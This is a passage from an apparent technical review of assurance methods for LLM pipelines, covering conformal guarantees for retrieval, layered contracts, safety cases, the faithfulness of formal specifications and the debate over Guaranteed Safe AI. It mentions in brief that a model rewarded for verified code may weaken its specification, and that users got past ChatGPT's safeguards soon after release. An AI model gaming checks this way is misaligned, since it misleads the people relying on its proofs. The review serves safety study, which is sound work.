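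Here too, a higher target makes the sets larger and less precise:

| Target for supporting evidence | Achieved | Average passages returned | Average share that support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83.0% | 2.03 | 57% |
| 90% | 92.1% | 3.26 | 45% |
| 95% | 96.6% | 4.87 | 33% |

At the 95% target, a reviewer nearly always receives a supporting passage but has to find it among others that mostly don't support the claim. The guarantee doesn't cover the system's own verdict on the claim. With a weaker scoring model, coverage at the 90% target fell only to 87.7%, while the share of correct verdicts fell from about 90% to 52%.

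### Guarantees that an empty answer satisfies

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which gives the user one answer with its doubtful claims removed. Software splits each calibration answer into claims, scores them and finds the lowest cut-off at which every remaining claim is true. Conformal prediction then picks a cut-off high enough for, say, 95% of answers. This guarantees that, at least 95% of the time, every claim left in a new answer is true, though an answer with no claims left also counts as a success.

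In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested two models on three sets of 60 questions, using a system that can search several times before it answers. Without filtering, 55.6% to 76.0% of answers contained only supported claims. With filtering at a 95% target, the rate rose to 95.8% to 97.2%, but only 9.7% to 51.4% of answers still contained anything, and the filter kept 4.4% to 31.1% of the claims.

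Under the stricter target, the worst case was GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where only 71.7% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. At an 85% target, 74.3% were fully supported, and nearly five times as many non-empty answers were left. The stricter target therefore produced more empty answers without clearly making the rest more reliable.

These figures are rough, since each test used 30 questions and the model that wrote the answers also judged them. The filter probably removed so much partly because the calibration set was small. With 30 answers, the standard rule for a 95% target picks the strictest of their 30 cut-offs, so a single unusual answer can determine how much the filter removes. Both models are well behind today's, and a model that makes fewer unsupported claims should lose less to the filter.

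In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction only to select passages. A separate classifier then detects up to 77% of the answers that are inconsistent with those passages, so it misses at least 23%.

### What happens when the data change

Conformal guarantees can fail when live questions differ from the calibration questions. Jenkins and Cardei calibrated and tested their method on separate parts of FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia. At an 80% target, it found refuting evidence 67.3% of the time. They attribute much of the shortfall to differences between the Wikipedia pages in the two parts. When they applied a cut-off from FEVER to the first dataset, the method found supporting evidence 77.9% of the time, against a 90% target.

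They also tried the method in a small working pipeline, which produced 194 claims. Retrieval had found no supporting passage for 176 of them, so the guarantee for supporting evidence didn't cover them. The system should have declined to judge the 142 claims with no evidence for or against them, but it gave a verdict on every one.

Chen and colleagues tested the claim filter assuming perfect retrieval. When they calibrated it on GPT-4's claims and used it on another model's, the share of fully true answers could fall below the target, most of all in mathematics. That share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. A team would also have to know that proportion in advance.

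*C-RAG* (2024) gives a risk guarantee for RAG that still holds when the test data shifts, provided that the measure of risk has a fixed maximum. A simpler bound follows from counting. If at most 5 in every 100 questions change to a different kind, the failure rate can rise by at most 5 percentage points, even if every new question fails. However, it is difficult to find out how many questions have changed.

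### Three layers of probabilistic contracts

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single check can establish that an agent is safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their example is a care-home robot that must visit three residents and bring water if needed. Before it moves, one layer checks its plan against the instructions and the home's rules. A second layer uses sensors to check whether the robot is certified for the current conditions, and cancels a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A third limits the robot's speed and force as it moves. Each layer has a probabilistic contract, and its guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

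With illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, the union bound gives at least 77% for the whole system. A more precise calculation uses the chain rule of probability:

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) = p_1 \times p_{2 \mid 1} \times p_{3 \mid 1,2}$$

Here $p_{2 \mid 1}$ is the second layer's success rate in runs where the first has succeeded, and $p_{3 \mid 1,2}$ is the third layer's rate when both earlier layers have. If the first layer removes plans that would have caused failures later, these rates might be 94% and 96%, which gives an overall success rate of 85.7%. The formula does not assume that the layers succeed independently. It is hard to compensate for a weak layer by improving the others. If the second layer's rate drops to 75%, the union bound falls to 62%, and raising the other two rates to 99% raises the bound only to 73%.

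One of the paper's other formulas is wrong. It adds back the chance that each pair of layers fails together and presents the result as a lower bound, but this counts a run as safe when all three fail. In the paper's own example, the supposed lower bound is 83.0%, which is higher than the exact value of 82.6%. The example also gives two exact answers to the same question, 82.6% and 85.7%, because its illustrative rates are inconsistent.

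The claim that three layers are the minimum is also weaker than it sounds. The proof largely assumes its conclusion, because it starts from three requirements that each put one check at a different time. The staged design is still useful for a robot, but the third layer may have little to do in an assistant that only sends text.

### Guarantees that weaken gradually

An ordinary contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, even if it fails only slightly. Bensalem and colleagues propose contracts in which a small breach of the assumption weakens the guarantee by at most a proportional amount. Suppose a contract guarantees that a robot will stay at least 50 centimetres from people if its distance sensor is accurate. If the sensor is wrong by 3 centimetres, a contract of this kind could still guarantee 47 centimetres.

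This requires a way to measure the size of a breach. A sensor's breach can be measured in centimetres, but the paper concedes that nobody has an adequate measure for the meaning of text. Changing one word in a policy, from "employees" to "contractors", may reverse the answer, while rewording the whole policy may leave the answer unchanged.

They also concede that the success rates are hard to estimate. Each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones, so statistical methods for independent samples don't apply. Errors in the estimates add up across layers, and a team has to measure again whenever the model changes. Layers that run on the same model may all fail together. The union bound still holds in that case, but it may be so pessimistic that a team rejects a system that is safe enough. The design covers only single agents and doesn't address usefulness, so a layer that blocked every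 action would count as safe.

### Building a safety case from components' evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes building one automatically from test results for the system's components. Each result becomes a record containing the property, a description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context in which the result holds. The evidence includes a digital fingerprint of the exact dataset or model tested, so nobody can reuse an old result for a new version without being noticed.

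Rules then combine the records. In Zhao's illustration, a company merges 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate with 2,000 that are 80% accurate, and the software calculates a new accuracy:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 8{,}000 + 0.80 \times 2{,}000}{10{,}000} = 0.92$$

Another rule makes truthfulness, a high-level property, depend on other properties. The system counts as truthful only if its data are certified as accurate and the search finds enough of the relevant passages. The software blocks a release if a requirement fails, and it keeps checking after release. If the rate of factual errors in live answers rises above 4%, the software restores the previous version.

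The 92% figure is correct for a document picked at random, but people ask about some documents more often than others. If half of all questions concern the new documents, the average accuracy behind the answers is 87.5%.

The "conservative" rule in a second example is less cautious than Zhao suggests. Two models that score 80% and 60% for robustness vote, and the rule gives the pair the lower score. But if a correct result requires both models to be right, their failure rates of 20% and 40% can add up to 60% under the union bound, so the pair could score as little as 40%.

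The largest gap concerns what each number counts. One of Zhao's sample release policies requires certified data, a search score above 90% and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) above 95%. If the data are 92% accurate, it is tempting to multiply:

$$0.92 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.79$$

This product isn't the probability of anything, because the first number is a share of documents, the second describes results on test questions, and the third is a share of attacks. Multiplying is valid only when each rate applies to the runs in which the earlier components succeeded. Adding the failure rates doesn't give a valid bound either, because the union bound requires them all to describe the same collection of runs.

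Zhao doesn't multiply these numbers, and the policy checks each one separately. A record's context part could hold the information needed to prevent the mistake, but none of the rules compares contexts. A type could enforce this comparison, just as it catches mismatched encoders. If every rate were labeled with its test population, a checker could reject the combination of "98% on employee questions" and "95% on contractor questions".

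A team can avoid the problem by following one sample of real questions through the whole pipeline:

| Stage | Runs still correct | Success rate at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | |
| Retriever finds the right passages | 950 | 95.0% |
| Writer's claims are all supported | 931 | 98.0% |
| Checker marks every claim correctly | 922 | 99.0% |

Here multiplying the three rates gives the correct overall rate, 92.2%, because each stage's rate is measured only on runs that were correct after the previous stage. If the team replaces the Writer, it can keep the Retriever's 95% as long as the questions stay similar. It has to measure the new Writer and remeasure the Checker, because the Checker will receive different drafts.

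## What does a passed check leave unproved?

A passed check shows only that models of the components satisfy a formal statement. It doesn't prove that the statement matches the company's written requirement, that the requirement matches what the company intended, or that the running software matches the models.

Take the rule that no internal passage may reach a recipient outside the company. The policy assistant could defeat the purpose of this rule at any of four steps, although the proof is correct:

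| Step | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Writing down the intention | The company wants to keep its internal prices from contractors. The rule covers only what the assistant sends them, so an employee can ask for a price and forward the answer. |
| Formalising the requirement | The formal statement treats anyone with a company email address as an insider, and some contractors have one. |
| Modelling the components | The model of the Sender assumes that each address belongs to one person, but one address is a mailing list with outside members. |
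| Running the system | The proof is about the current Sender, but one server still runs last year's version, which doesn't check labels. |

ComfyTy's proof, for instance, rules out the last two kinds of error only by assuming that every schema is faithful.

### Where proved code still failed

Lean (2026), the project behind the Lean proof language, describes how an AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved the new version correct. One of the main theorems states that decompressing a compressed file returns the original.

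In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a Claude agent tested lean-zip, the program in the title, with over 105 million runs, many on malformed files. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found a way to crash the unverified part that reads zip archives. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program runs on and which the proofs assume is correct.

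The proof checker is also part of the trusted base. The July 2026 release notes of Lean (2026) describe a bug that let a malicious program make the checker accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. A separate checker called nanoda had a different bug, and an attacker could have written a proof that exploited both. The developers have fixed both bugs. Continuity, the payment design described earlier, similarly depends on its signed directory.

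The zlib theorem also shows how little a true statement can require. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it, so the theorem alone doesn't establish that the program compresses anything. (The program also passed zlib's tests, which is better evidence of that.)

### A true theorem about the wrong thing

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example. Someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the formal statement requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the statement doesn't require the output to contain the original items. In the policy assistant, an empty draft would satisfy "every claim cites a passage" because it contains no claims.

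A statement that is too strong is easier to notice than one that is too weak, which passes without any warning. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false by accident. The theorem says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so $a = b = c = 0$ is a solution. Nobody can prove the faulty version, and the failure gives people a reason to reread it.

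Checking that a formal proof establishes the right theorem matters more now that AI can produce proofs quickly. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. Anthropic's AI-generated proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines and took 11 days. A program checks those lines, so nobody needs to read them all. But a person still has to establish that the theorem is the right one, and producing proofs faster doesn't reduce that work.

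Even reading the statement can take a lot of work. Xena estimates that the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and its writer has met nobody who claims to have checked all the difficult ones. The policy assistant's rule poses the same problem on a small scale, because the definitions of "internal" and "outside the company" it depends on may be in other files.

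A reader can also mistake a proof of one result for a proof of another. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For one paper on a conjecture from 1960, the code proves only a corollary.

### How often do models write the wrong statement?

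*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could formalise 581 programming-contest problems. A formal statement counted as faithful if it accepted every valid input and correct output in a set of tests and rejected the invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the tests came from contestants trying to break each other's programs. The best agent, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%.

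Without the tests that a statement should reject, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored about 77%, which means that many of its statements were too weak. When asked for an ordinary Python program instead, it solved 153 of 187 problems for which it wrote an unfaithful statement, so the problems themselves weren't always too hard for it. Newer models probably do better, but contest problems are also worded more precisely than most company policies.

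A model often sees the code as well as the requirement, and the code may be wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs. Each model received a requirement and a program and wrote a formal statement. It was not told whether the program was correct. A verifier then tried to prove that the program satisfied the statement.

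| Model | Incorrect programs given a faithful statement | Incorrect programs that passed | Correct programs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 3.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24.6% | 9.2% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 24.3% | 7.6% | 15.6% |

Incorrect programs had a low pass rate, but most correct programs failed too, so a pass is weaker evidence of correctness than that rate alone suggests. If half of all submitted programs were incorrect, about one in eight programs that passed with GPT-5.5 would be incorrect, and nearly two in five with GPT-5.4-mini.

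In most of these false passes, the model had copied the program's mistake into the statement. Similarly, a model that writes the Sender's contract by reading a Sender that discards uncertainty marks might declare that discarding them is correct. Such copying can also raise the pass rate. On the correct programs, the models' statements passed more often when the models saw only the code (22.7%) than when they also saw the requirement (18.5%).

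The models ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered the scores. Wang and colleagues also couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's statements, many of them complex, so its true share of faithful statements may be higher than 26%.

### Catching a wrong statement

The most direct way to check a formal statement is to run it on known examples, as Agarwal and colleagues did. A team could collect old drafts from the policy assistant, have people mark which ones broke the rule, and see whether the statement agrees. This finds only the errors that those examples expose. Asking a model to judge the statement is less reliable. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own statements that the tests had shown to be wrong, it approved 49 of them.

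A team can also test a specification by looking for a useless program that satisfies it. Amster and colleagues mention AlphaVerus, an earlier system that does this because a model rewarded for verified code may otherwise learn to weaken the specification. For the policy assistant, the team could try a Writer that returns nothing and a Checker that confirms everything.

Their own tool, claimcheck, translates the statement back into English. The translating model never sees the original requirement, so it can't fill in what the statement ought to contain. A second model then compares the two English texts. In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the translation said the program returned everything except the last element.

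Claimcheck was right about 88% to 93% of the time across four formal languages, averaging its accuracy on faithful and defective statements. A single model that saw both the requirement and the statement scored 80% to 84%, or 83% to 89% with a checklist. Most of claimcheck's gain over the better single-model setup came from fewer false alarms. On Lean statements it caught fewer defects, 88.4% compared with 95.9%, which is a serious drawback if missing a defect would do more harm than a false alarm. With the strongest judge model, a variant of claimcheck was at most one percentage point better than the single model with the checklist.

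Asking a model several times and taking the most common answer can fail if the model keeps making the same mistake. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, describe a task to find the last place where a number in a list is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. The most common statement, produced in 8 of 30 attempts, allowed −1 for every list, while the correct one appeared in only 5.

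One method builds two small formal languages for each task and has the model write the same statement separately in each. The languages have different structures, so the model can't repeat the same formula with new words. A solver then accepts the statement only if it can prove that the two versions mean the same thing. On one benchmark, the share of accepted statements that were correct was 12.0% higher than with the best of three simpler methods, and on another it was 42.9% higher. Disagreement between the two versions sometimes reveals an ambiguity in the original request.

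*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) also compares two formal versions, but produces the second from an English translation of the first. If the two differ, the method finds the translation step that failed and repairs only that step.

For company rules, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking that each relevant requirement has at least one formal rule. This can reveal a missing rule, but an incorrect rule would still count. Similarly, in the handoff experiments, a correct quotation could come with an incorrect condition. *PolicyGuard* (2026) separates a rule's logic from the true-or-false questions a model answers about a document. If the system misses a violation, a model diagnoses whether the rule or one of the questions was at fault.

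People can review a formal rule more easily if they see what it allows. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that calculates which requests an access policy permits and has a model simplify the description. The tool rejects the simplification if it differs too much from the calculated set. On the hardest part of a review task, the tool raised people's accuracy from 39% to 93%.

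No automatic method can settle every case. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can solve in general. The paper also argues that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof. Such a mismatch wouldn't make the Lean proof invalid. A pipeline team needs only the formal statement to match the requirement, and it can ask the person who wrote the requirement what they meant.

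### What to check again after a change

A theorem about a pipeline has the form

$$A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n \Rightarrow S$$

where $S$ is the safety constraint and each $A_i$ is an assumption, such as "the Sender checks every label". A change to the pipeline can't make this theorem false, but it can make one of the assumptions false, and then the theorem no longer guarantees $S$. If each assumption names the component and version it is about, a team can look up which ones a change affects.

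Karayannidis separates three questions that a test of a running pipeline mixes: whether the design meets its specification, whether the running code does what the design says, and whether the incoming data meet the design's preconditions. If the design and code stay the same, only the third question has to be checked again for new data.

For the policy assistant, four common changes would have these effects:

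| Change | Still valid | Check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model for the Writer | Wiring checks, label rules and the proof about uncertainty marks | Whether replies fit the schema, how many claims have support, and how well the Checker judges the new drafts |
| New purchasing tool | Proofs that each old component preserves a shared condition | Whether the new tool preserves it too, all searches for missing approvals, and dangerous combinations of tools |
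| Re-indexed documents | Wiring checks and proofs about the code | The encoder named in the index, the audience labels, the Retriever's error rate and any conformal cut-off |
| Reworded company policy | Proofs about the code | Formal rules based on the old wording, and the expected answers to test questions |

If the team replaces the Writer, the proof about uncertainty marks still holds because it doesn't depend on the Writer behaving well, but the team has to measure error rates again. Guarantees that depend less on a model's behaviour therefore take less work to maintain.

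An old proof still passes if a provider updates a model without changing its name, or if a document store loses its audience labels, and the team gets no signal to repeat its measurements. The team can use fixed model versions where the provider offers them and run the same test questions on a schedule. Changes that break a proof are easier to notice because they produce an error. Computational Complexity (2026) recalls that theorems written for one early version of Lean might break in the next, so people constantly had to update their libraries.

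Reusing old evidence in a new setting can be dangerous. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and told regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The subsystem worked differently in the airliner in important ways, and Boeing didn't tell the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and regulators grounded the fleet.

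### Safety of the whole organisation

Boeing's error was organisational as well as technical. Kroll and colleagues blame business pressure for the suppression of safety work, and they use the case to argue that safety is a property of the whole system of people, organisations and technology. They draw on Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, who holds that an accident can happen even when no component has failed. On this view, good test results for each component are necessary but don't establish that the system is safe.

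One example is a model that selected patients for extra medical care. Its developers used past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill people were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been concerned about bias. A proof that the software correctly ranked patients by cost would not have prevented this.

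The policy assistant could fail in a similar way. Suppose it marks half of all claims as unconfirmed. Staff get used to the warning and stop reading it, and their managers praise them for quick purchases. Someone then buys a laptop based on an unsupported claim, even though every component met its contract and both safety constraints held.

This is a strong objection to treating a passed check as proof of safety, but formal specifications can still be useful as one tool among others. In Leveson's kind of analysis, a team looks for hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm, and then removes them or adds controls. A formal specification can express some of those controls. Once the team has found the hazard in the laptop example, it could require the purchasing tool to refuse any order that rests on an unconfirmed claim, and then prove that every route to a purchase includes this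 test. It would still have to ask staff whether they avoid the tool by phoning the supplier.

Kroll and colleagues would probably accept such a control but disagree that it solves the problem, because they think safety needs continual work. The table of changes supports them on this point, since even a correct proof needs someone to keep its assumptions true.

### The debate about Guaranteed Safe AI

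Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to include much more of the outside world in the proof. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

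*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes a similar scheme, in which a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow an upper limit on the probability of harm. They want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and they say society should ideally decide together how much risk is acceptable.

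They mainly argue that testing can't give enough confidence in a very capable system. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also apply only while conditions stay similar, and powerful AI is likely to change those conditions. They compare this to bridge building, where about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

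Most of the published criticism concerns the world model. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules. He doubts that, even with such rules, anyone could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. The speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same point about biology, and thinks one proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in that field. The speaker supports verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other safety work.

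Dalrymple and colleagues have a partial answer. A world model that includes everything that could happen doesn't have to predict what will happen, and they recommend including too much rather than too little. This works well for some constraints. To protect internal prices, the policy assistant's world model could assume that anything sent to an outside address becomes public, without any theory of how contractors behave.

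The same approach breaks down when harm depends on how people react. Nearly any answer about company policy could lead some manager to make a bad purchase. If the model included every such reaction, the assistant could say almost nothing. Leaving some out requires evidence that they are unlikely, and that evidence would have to come from observation and testing, the methods the proposal was meant to improve on.

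Another response is to shift some of the verification from the world to the AI. *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated method that extracts the algorithm a small neural network has learned, writes it as Python code and proves it correct. The speaker gives what they call a toy example, a network that adds numbers. They also argue that artificial general intelligence should be illegal without quantitative safety limits, just as drugs are.

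Since 2024, AI has made proofs far easier to produce, which helps mainly with the verifier. The 2026 measurements of formalisation show that specifications are still a weak point, and easier proofs don't supply the missing knowledge about biology or human behaviour. Some recent work therefore sets a narrower goal. *Containment Verification* (2026) seeks guarantees that don't depend on whether the AI has the goals its developers intended. *LeanGuard* (2026) uses a proved procedure to decide whether an agent's tool call is allowed, given a policy that people have reviewed, the history of the run and trusted information about the current state. Such a guarantee needs no model of biology, but it covers only what the agent does through its tools.
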